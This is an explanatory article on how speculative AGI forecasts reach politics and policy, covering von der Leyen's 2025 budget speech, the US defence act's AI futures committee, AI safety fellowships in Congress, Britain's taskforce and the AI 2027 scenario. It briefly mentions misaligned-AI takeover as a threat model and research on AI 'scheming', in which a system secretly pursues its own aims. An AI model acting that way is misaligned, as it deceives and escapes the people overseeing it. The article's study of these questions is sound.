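# How speculative claims about AGI reach political programs and policy

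## What counts as a speculative claim about AGI, and how its influence is traced

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Researchers have argued for decades about whether anyone will build it, when, and what would happen next. Since about 2023, heads of government, legislators and international officials have taken up these predictions in speeches, reports and laws. The predictions come from researchers, forecasters, campaigners and company executives, and they often change before they reach the people who act on them.

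One such prediction is unusually well documented. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), given on 20 May, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, cited AI as one reason to make the EU budget more flexible. She said the people who negotiated the current budget thought AI "would only approach human reasoning around 2050", whereas "we expect this to happen already next year". The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind this claim. About three months later, according to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its staff's professional knowledge, scientific literature and four people: the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang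 of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. On 10 November scientists published a letter asking von der Leyen to retract the claim. It had more than 70 signatures when RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* appeared, and more than 200 within days. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the next year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested.

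The speech named no one, gave no probability and did not explain what "human reasoning" meant. It presented the view as something "we expect", though the Commission later traced it to four individuals. Coverage of the criticism also changed some details. *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) listed only the three executives and left out Bengio, the one academic, and the word "superintelligence" in its headline does not appear in the speech. The ICCL also complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had used ChatGPT in preparing its reply, which set out the evidence for the claim. ChatGPT is made by OpenAI, whose chief executive was one of the four people the Commission credited.

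### The terms, and why officials do not share them

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. A forecast gives a future event a probability or a date; von der Leyen's "next year" was a rough forecast. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, which its writers may or may not consider the most likely. A speculative claim is a claim about future AI that the available evidence cannot yet settle. Some speculative claims are careful, and some turn out to be right.

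A speculative claim about AGI requires more than knowledge of today's systems. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) divides the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. It traces the split to three questions that technical skill only partly helps to answer: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether progress will keep its present shape. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 over fears about AI, has attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to mood and described himself as "mildly depressed". Progress since the paper was published has favoured those who expected the trend to continue, but it does not show where the trend will end.

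Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that promises of civilisational change at no particular date are nearly impossible to verify in the present, which helps to keep attention and investment flowing. This criticism is fair for undated promises but applies much less to forecasts that name a year, because anyone can check them when that year arrives.

Even a dated forecast about AGI can be checked only as well as its definition allows, and officials have used very different definitions. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a large government programme to acquire AGI. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the commission had in mind systems at least as good as people in all cognitive domains, which "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". Read literally, that is close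 to superintelligence. Senators set a lower bar in a bill before the U.S. Congress in July 2025: systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". Because that wording requires only potential, and only across most tasks, by late 2026 a reader could make a decent case that existing systems meet it. The commission's wording would be much harder to satisfy.

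Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, used several definitions of AGI in a single interview with the journalist Ezra Klein. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) lists them. The conversation began with a system better than a person at anything done behind a computer, moved to the weaker "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and ended close to systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio jokes that this last definition would cover calculators. That is a little unfair, since people loosen their terms when they talk, but a listener could have come away with any of these meanings.

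Congress then avoided the problem by leaving "artificial general intelligence" undefined. The senators' bill would have created an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee in the Department of Defense. The version that became law in December 2025, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual act that sets US defence policy, renames it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The list of duties uses "artificial general intelligence" four times, but the section defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027, and its members must decide for themselves what counts as AGI.

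### Three framings

People who hold the safety-oriented framing think that advanced AI may cause catastrophe or escape human control, so governments should regulate, slow or stop its development. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were building advanced AI. The much older Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes further and wants an international "off switch" for the development of superintelligence.

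Accelerationists see faster AI development as the main source of human benefit or national strength, and want obstacles to it removed. The best-known text for this view is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist. He traces everything good to growth and holds that more technology can solve any material problem. He treats caution as a cause of harm because delay deprives people of the benefits. He has also dismissed those who warn about AI as naive, or as executives hoping for rules that would shut out new competitors.

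Adherents of the critical framing doubt the whole subject. They think talk of AGI serves the people who promote it, and that policy should address harms AI already causes, such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) wants affected communities to have a say in research and the right to refuse a technology. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, apply the framing to von der Leyen's speech; Shrishak works for the ICCL and signed the scientists' letter. They argue speculation costs taxpayers money. Their figures support this only loosely, because the Commission expects to spend about €7 million over three years on its own generative AI tool, and an institution could buy such a tool without believing anything about AGI.

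Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared the three framings using one manifesto-like text for each: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), Andreessen's manifesto, and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022). They examined what future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and how much room people have to change course. MIRI fears collapse and looks to global coordination, Andreessen looks to markets, and DAIR looks to communities. But all three texts present the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the proposed remedy, which Oldenburg and Papyshev think narrows the range of policies that governments consider.

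The comparison is useful for sorting arguments, but it is weak evidence about movements because it uses only one text for each group. MIRI is among the most pessimistic safety organisations, so its paper is a poor guide to what a typical safety researcher believes, and Andreessen's text gives one person's views. The DAIR text is mostly about how to conduct research, so it is hard to compare with two arguments about the fate of civilisation. The shared determinism may also come partly from the choice of manifestos, because anyone who calls for urgent action has to claim that things will go badly without it.

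Oldenburg and Papyshev also match the framings to actual policies. For example, they read President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as based on the belief that more computing power means more danger, because it used a compute threshold, a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They acknowledge that these matches rest on resemblance, calling it "unclear how exactly these ideas enter the policymakers' imaginaries", and recommend interviews with the people involved.

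### Theories of how ideas reach governments

Peter Haas gave the standard account of how experts influence policy in a 1992 article in the journal *International Organization*. He defined an "epistemic community" as a network of recognised experts who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. These experts have the most influence when officials are uncertain, because a minister who does not understand a problem cannot tell which policy serves the country's interests and turns to people who seem to understand it. The experts' description of the problem then limits which responses officials consider. Some of the experts take jobs in ministries or advisory bodies, where their view of the problem becomes routine.

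AGI is highly uncertain, so on Haas's account experts should have a great deal of influence over AGI policy. But the same uncertainty makes it hard for them to meet one of the four features, shared standards of evidence, because they first need to agree on how to test claims. Haas also distinguished epistemic communities from interest groups by saying that experts should withdraw from the policy debate if their causal beliefs fail, while an interest group would carry on. Whether AI safety experts fit his description is a separate question.

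Governments also influence one another through what researchers call policy diffusion, in which one government's choice changes the odds that another adopts the same policy. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (2008), Charles Shipan and Craig Volden followed anti-smoking rules through the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence of four mechanisms. In learning, a city looks at whether a rule worked elsewhere. In competition, it tries to avoid losing business, such as restaurant customers who could drive to the next town to smoke. In imitation, it copies a larger city in order to resemble it, whatever the results. In coercion, a higher or stronger government compels it, as states did when they overrode city rules. Smaller cities were more prone to imitate and more exposed to competition and coercion.

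Most people would hope that policies spread through learning, but learning is hardest for AGI policy. A city could count smokers and restaurant receipts after a smoking ban, but no government can yet study how a rival's AGI policy performed when AGI arrived. Competition and imitation therefore probably spread AGI policies more than learning does.

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes the policy window, a short period when a recognised problem, an available proposal and political will coincide. Advocates cannot easily open a window, but they can prepare a proposal in advance. Someone who offers a mediocre proposal during a window may therefore look far more influential than someone who offered a better one a year too early.

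### Four grades of evidence

Claims that some group "shaped" AI policy are common, and they can rest on very different kinds of evidence, which are useful to separate into four grades.

Exposure means that an official encountered the claim. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the US Congress in 2024 that people in public debate often dismiss AGI as a pipe dream or a marketing ploy, while engineers at large companies treat it as "an entirely serious goal". Her testimony proves that Congress heard this claim, but not that the claim influenced policy.

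Attribution means that the official credits the claim to its source. Less than two weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed new steps towards global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini quote him urging the world to "take those warnings seriously". His version was also stronger than the statement, which listed extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Guterres said scientists had declared AI an existential threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war". Fisher and Severini point out that experts were deeply divided on the view he presented as their verdict.

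Adoption means that a claim's content appears in an official text. Section 1535 is a clear case, and it comes from an earlier Senate bill. Congress Docket's summary of that bill, *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee*, lists the same co-chairs, deadline for setting up the committee and expiry date as the law. The European Commission's AI Continent plan is another case. Shrishak and Birhane quote its statement that the next generation of models is "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities, towards Artificial General Intelligence". A text can adopt a claim without crediting anyone.

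A claim has an effect if a decision would have been different without it. Von der Leyen's speech does not show this. She wanted a flexible budget because of the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, floods and changing trade rules as well as AI, and she would very likely have asked for one even if nobody had mentioned human reasoning. The evidence for an effect is stronger for Section 1535. Much of the committee's work concerns systems more advanced than any that exist, and it is hard to imagine Congress creating it if nobody had been predicting AGI. This inference applies only to predictions in general and does not show that any particular forecaster, company or campaign had an effect.

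Most cases fall short at this last grade. Several causes usually act at once. In the months when a scenario circulates, a new model may come out, a rival country may announce a plan and a lobbyist may call. Officials also cite whatever supports a position they already hold, so a claim quoted in a speech may not have influenced them. The Commission's list of four names has a further weakness. It answered a request made after the speech, so it may record what persuaded von der Leyen's staff, or only what they could find when asked.

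Advocates also have reason to overstate their effect, because their funders and supporters want results. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, lists Section 1535 in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, and writes of a neighbouring section that it "helped ensure this provision survived conference", the stage at which the House and Senate settle their differences. The group may well be right, but only the negotiators could confirm it, and they have their own reasons to claim or share credit. Better evidence would come from dated drafts that show when a phrase was added, interviews with people who opposed the measure, or similar governments that heard the same claim and decided differently.

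### Whether a claim was true, and whether it was well founded

Some claims that were speculative between 2023 and 2025 have since come true. One was that AI systems would soon find and exploit software security flaws by themselves. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be strong partners in AI* reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model can scan vast amounts of code on its own and chain together previously unknown flaws. US authorities had by then forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models over national security concerns, and von der Leyen was asking a G7 meeting, with Amodei present, to ensure that Europeans could use the best ones. The prediction she had made for 2026 in her budget speech looks much better now than it did to the scientists who called it unscientific.

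Whether a claim was true is a separate question from whether it was well founded when an official used it, which depends on the evidence the official had at the time. Von der Leyen's staff had the views of three executives with a financial interest in high expectations, the views of one eminent researcher, and an unspecified reading of the literature. Her critics' evidence looked stronger. Salvaggio cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, published in March 2025, in which 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey question was about a method and not a date, so Salvaggio's headline about what researchers think is imminent goes beyond it. Still, an official who read that survey in 2025 and planned for slow progress would have had better grounds than von der Leyen but made a less accurate prediction.

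## The expert community behind AGI forecasts and its route into government

Many of the people who have studied the dangers of AGI longest work in a field called AI safety. It grew from the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI about 25 years ago, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The field gained a university base in 2016, when the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Much of the field's money comes from donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar and ranks AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Whether the field is an epistemic community depends on how well it meets Haas's four requirements.

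### How well the field fits Haas's description

The field easily meets the requirement of shared values. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that the welfare of future people should weigh heavily in decisions today. Extinction would prevent every later generation from existing, so a longtermist will work hard to avoid even a small chance of it. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes effective altruists as mostly young, white, male and highly educated, and says they meet at annual conferences and often share houses. Hinton and Bengio are exceptions, since both came to the subject after long careers in mainstream machine learning.

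Most of the field also shares a causal story in which companies will build systems more capable than people, those systems may pursue goals nobody intended, and people may then be unable to stop them. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how human-level AI might develop. Many named a takeover by misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended) as the main threat, but McLean met more opposition to this view than expected. The interviews suggest that the field has a standard view to dissent from, which is probably enough agreement for Haas's purposes, though 17 interviews are too few to show how common the dissent is.

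Nearly everyone in the field wants governments to guard against catastrophe, but they disagree about how, and MIRI's off switch is only one proposal. According to the Politico investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, recommended that Congress license developers of advanced AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

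The fit is worst on standards of evidence. Safety researchers rely on arguments, forecasts and tests of existing models, and they disagree about how much each proves. Many also publish outside the usual channels. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that researchers often post findings first on LessWrong, a web forum. It also gives the reasons they offered David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, for avoiding the established machine learning conferences. Some said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, while others did not know how to write that kind of paper or were too busy.

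People who take the risks seriously have criticized this looseness. One group of researchers, quoted in Transformer, studied work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. They compared it to attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, in which researchers hoping for a result read too much into what they saw. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a common code for the field that would require researchers to document their work, open it to checking and disclose the results of adversarial tests.

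The field also lacks the backing of a wider profession. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics saw it as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. This has changed quickly. Applications to MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. But researchers still disagree about what the field is. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that the obvious definition, research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, does not match how safety researchers and organisations talk about their own work.

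### How the community forms its views and spreads

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues nevertheless call the field an epistemic community in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024). They use the term for groups with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. A group can fit this description even if its methods fail to settle disputes or persuade outsiders, so their conclusion is compatible with the doubts above.

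Ahmed and colleagues studied four sites where the community develops its ideas and passes them on: web forums and career advising, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Forums and career advisers teach newcomers the vocabulary and tell them which problems matter. Forecasting turns beliefs about AGI into dates and probabilities, and safety research turns the same beliefs into technical problems. Prize competitions offer money for work on questions the organisers have chosen. To show how a person might move through these sites, the researchers imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading about how to make them safer.

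Many such people end up in positions of some influence. Ahmed and colleagues, who developed their work at CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, argue that members of the community have spread through companies, universities and policy organisations, which "ensures their continued input into global discourse about AI". *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a notice on an effective altruism website, shows how career advice can lead people into government. It advertises paid placements in federal agencies and congressional offices under the heading "Global catastrophic risks", and recommends them as a way to test one's fit for a career.

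The study is good evidence of how people come to hold the community's views, but weaker evidence of what happens once they reach a policy job. A post in an agency only gives someone a chance to be heard. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, quotes the same argument but is more cautious about it. Frazier took a section on AI risks in a Senate working group's 2024 policy roadmap as a sign of the community's political relevance, but also noted that the call for a pause in AI development had won headlines without slowing it.

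### Why experts persuade, and which experts

Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had asked earlier when AI experts succeed with governments. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, treated everyone who worked on AI or campaigned about it as a single epistemic community and looked at their activism between 2013 and 2019. He took it more or less for granted that this group shared causal beliefs, standards of validity and policy projects. He spent more effort on five conditions, borrowed from earlier research, under which such communities persuade:

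- The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
- The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them.
- The issue involves technical systems and respected data, and the experts' goals fit those of existing institutions.
- The experts act early, or at a stage when technical staff make the decisions.
- The experts are more credible and more united than their rivals.

Belfield thought all five favoured the AI community. His main example was autonomous weapons, where a campaign launched in 2013 helped put the subject on the agenda of UN arms talks within a year. About 4,500 AI and robotics researchers later signed a letter of concern. The campaign did not win a ban. Armies had not yet used such weapons, and Belfield thought the campaign would remain less persuasive until there was data on the harm they cause. The lack of data on harm is an even greater difficulty for AGI forecasters.

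He also warned that the community's influence might shrink as the subject became less new and more political. The subject has stayed new, because each generation of models raises fresh problems, but it has become political. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, blamed public dislike of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*). By September 2026 the administration was attacking effective altruism by name for spreading "doom" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Links to the movement once helped safety researchers get a hearing, but may now lead some officials to refuse them one.

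Belfield's condition about unity also looks doubtful. The community he described included OpenAI and CHAI alongside the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute, which study bias and other present harms. These groups now belong to fields that do little work together. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes a 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just joined OpenAI for a year. Aaronson had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant roughly the same thing, then discovered that the two communities "despise each other".

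Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured this split in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keyword lists and then a language model to pick out those about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Of these papers, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and only 609 (9.5%) touched both.

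Roytburg and Miller then built a network linking authors who had written a paper together. In it, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same category. Just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, so the departure of a few people could eliminate most of those connections. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within a category to 90.7%.

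These figures describe co-authorship. Roytburg and Miller left out citations, which they considered a noisier signal, so the study does not show whether researchers in each field read the other's work. Their categories are also crude, because a single keyword from the other field's list is enough to make an author "mixed". Among authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as mixed, but this is weak evidence of real cooperation. The study also omits preprints and forum posts, where much of the most insular safety work appears, so the true gap could be wider than they found.

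Because of this split, the advice officials get depends largely on which network they consult. The safety network warns about loss of control, while the ethics network warns about discrimination and unaccountable decisions. In Washington, the safety network has been much better at placing its people where officials can easily consult them.

### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, trains experts in AI and biotechnology and places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay the salaries of such staff. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows.

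Bordelon found more than a dozen Open Philanthropy-funded AI fellows at work in October 2023. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the senators closest to majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed licensing AI developers. Open Philanthropy had also paid for much of the think-tank work that Congress relied on. It gave RAND more than $15 million in the spring of 2023, and it gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $97 million in two grants, in 2019 and 2021.

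Critics objected to the attention given to existential danger and to conflicts of interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said this attention would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the leading companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a stake. Open Philanthropy had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic, as it had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

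The funders disputed most of this. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that strict rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the institute did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. His account is a little hard to reconcile with a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", although Open Philanthropy also wrote there that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

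The Senate offices' accounts suggest the fellows had a smaller role than the headline implies. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy, and the fellow on the Senate Commerce Committee had worked mostly on a law about computer chips. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on licensing. Fellows were close to the drafting of AI bills, but Bordelon did not identify any clause they had written.

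The article has better evidence about RAND. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, wrote in an email that he had shared a detailed licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff of both parties. He asked the email's recipients to keep the document off the public internet; RAND later explained that it was not yet final. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel on existential risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony of Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". This counts as attribution because Romney credited his alarm to named witnesses. That Congress ended without passing a licensing law, so the attribution did not lead to adoption.

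The number of placements has grown considerably since then. In *Senior Program Associate*, a job advertisement from early 2026, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, some of them in the White House, and was adding 35 in 2026, its largest group so far. By July it was recruiting for 2027, with placements of up to two years, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Other organisations offer similar training. In *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (October 2026), the Federation of American Scientists announced a group of AI safety policy fellows, some of whom will work on how the government evaluates advanced models.

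These are still small numbers in a Congress that employs thousands of people, and Horizon is not the only source of technical help. TechCongress, an older programme that covers technology in general, placed 15 fellows in 2026, according to its *Where They're Serving*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has run a group of AI fellows with support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

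The programme probably succeeded mainly because Congress has too few people who understand the technology, so it accepts help from whoever will pay for it. Zwetsloot and the critics agree on this explanation, and Zwetsloot said he hoped for a day when fellowships like his would no longer be needed. Properly testing what fellows change would require comparing offices that took one with similar offices that did not, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

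Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving and become more open about its interest in policy. In July 2026 it announced that Caleb Watney would be its first managing director of public policy, overseeing its work on US AI policy and its relations with government (Coefficient Giving, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney*, 2026). Watney came from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster scientific and industrial growth. His background makes it harder to describe the foundation simply as a funder of "doom".

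### Ian Hogarth and the British taskforce

In Britain the route was shorter and depended much more on one person, Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies and co-author of the annual *State of AI* report. In April 2023 he published an essay in the Financial Times asking companies to slow the race to AGI. According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he warned that "God-like AI" could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and could make humanity obsolete or destroy it. He also urged companies to cooperate, spend more on safety research and accept some government oversight.

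About nine weeks later, on 18 June, the government named him chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, with £100 million of initial funding and a direct line to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Ministers had committed the money in April, the same month as the essay, according to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. The dates therefore do not suggest that the essay led to the taskforce. It may well have helped Hogarth get the job, though the announcement credits his business experience and his reports and does not mention the essay.

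The announcement kept the research part of the essay's message but left out God-like AI, extinction and the request to slow down. Sunak spoke of growth, better public services and developing AI "safely and responsibly", and Hogarth himself described a plan to "supercharge the field of AI safety". Companies had promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models so that it could build better evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

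The taskforce then hired from the network. According to its report, quoted in Computer Weekly, within 11 weeks it had recruited researchers with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft, CHAI, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. This is the move into public posts that Haas described. The evidence here shows more than officials' exposure to the field's ideas, because the state adopted its research programme and hired some of its staff, even though ministers left its most alarming predictions out of their announcement.

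### The charge of insularity

The close ties that helped the field reach officials also draw the most serious criticism of it. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on "transformative AI". Researchers, funders and company staff live in a few cities, share offices and sometimes marry one another. Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and founded a safety research centre, became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His wife advises Coefficient Giving on AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder, so critics of the field can depend on the same money.

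Insularity matters to officials because it makes agreement look stronger than it is. At the 2023 Senate hearing that frightened Romney, Alstott of RAND testified alongside Dewey Murdick, the director of CSET. Both institutions are respected, and both had received large grants from Open Philanthropy. RAND and CSET say their funders have no role in their conclusions, and there is no evidence that either witness was insincere. But donors tend to fund people who already share their concerns, so two witnesses with a shared funder add less independent evidence than their separate institutions suggest.

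Defenders of the field have a good explanation for why it became so closed. For about a decade hardly anyone else would work on these risks, so the people who did got to know each other, and the only donors who cared funded nearly all of them. The researchers also had reason to avoid slow academic review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in computer science also works poorly, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to do it.

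Safety researchers were early to study problems that mainstream researchers once dismissed and now work on, which is a strong point in the field's favour. It shows that they chose an important question, but not that their forecasts are reliable. The need for speed justifies publishing before review, but researchers can still ask a hostile outsider to check the result afterwards.

Frazier argues that the community is not insular, since it has members in many countries, includes lawyers and philosophers as well as engineers, and has no formal membership. This answers the charge of narrow self-interest better than the charge of shared assumptions, because people from many professions can still read the same forum and apply to the same funder. McLean's interviews are stronger evidence against insularity because they showed real disagreement within the field about its central claim.

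Model evaluations have probably been the field's most useful offer to government. An official can do little with a 10% chance of extinction, but can commission a test of whether a particular model helps people build a biological weapon. The test also produces numbers at the technical stage of policy, which fits two of Belfield's conditions. The results are as useful to an official who thinks AGI is a fantasy as to one who expects it next year. Evaluations therefore let safety researchers gain influence without winning the argument about AGI, although the researchers who design the tests still decide which dangers the government looks for.

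Government funding may reduce the field's dependence on one donor. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a study of the field's funding, finds that government spending overtook philanthropic spending around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia, the EU and others set up their own programmes. Staffing has changed more slowly than funding, because governments that want AI safety experts have mostly had to hire them from organisations built with philanthropic money.

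## How a scenario reaches politicians: the case of AI 2027

AI 2027 is a detailed story in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and have superintelligence by about the end of that year. The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, published it as a website in April 2025. Seven weeks later, US Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

*AI 2027* was written by members of the same network that supplies fellows to Congress and staff to safety institutes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI and resigned partly because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. Thomas Larsen did safety research at MIRI, and Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme. Romeo Dean, the fourth author, was finishing a master's degree at Harvard. The AI Futures Project's *About Us*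 page directs readers who want to get involved to the Horizon Fellowship and MATS.

### How the authors built the story

In an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that he and Kokotajlo began the work in early 2024. They thought that people who warned of an AI takeover rarely worked out how one would unfold, and that a concrete story would give critics something specific to dispute. Lifland also hoped a story would feel more urgent to a wide audience than an abstract argument. The team ran more than a dozen role-playing exercises, and hundreds of people reviewed the text. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it more engaging.

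Five forecasts support the story, covering compute, timelines, takeoff (the period between AI that automates coding and superintelligence), AI goals and security. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander complained that many readers had missed the forecasts, which he said turned a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution".

The forecasts influenced the story to very different degrees. The team did much of the compute forecast early and copied its numbers into the plot. For the AIs' goals, they listed several hypotheses and wrote the most likely one into the story, although Lifland recalls giving it only a 10% or 20% chance. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have required so much rewriting that the team made few changes. The takeoff forecast helped them space out the milestones, but otherwise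 they used these two forecasts mainly to explain their reasoning.

The year therefore came mostly from Kokotajlo's judgement when the project began. At the time, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027. He thought AI systems were already good at most things except long tasks, and that more training on long tasks might fix that. The published model is an argument that 2027 was a reasonable choice, and readers who assume it generated the date overestimate its role.

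### The timelines model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder". It defines this as a system that lets the company use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent coding 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

Their simpler method extends a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR records how long coding tasks take skilled people, then finds the longest tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. In early 2025 a leading model could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to complete tasks that take a person ten years.

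Going from 15 minutes to ten years of working time takes about 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, they would take about six years, until spring 2031. But Lifland also gave a 45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The 16 doublings would then take about three years, until spring 2028. On that assumption, even an infinite number of doublings would take only 45 months, so AI could handle tasks of any length by the end of 2028. The full model also allows for cost, speed and the help that AI gives to researchers, but the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

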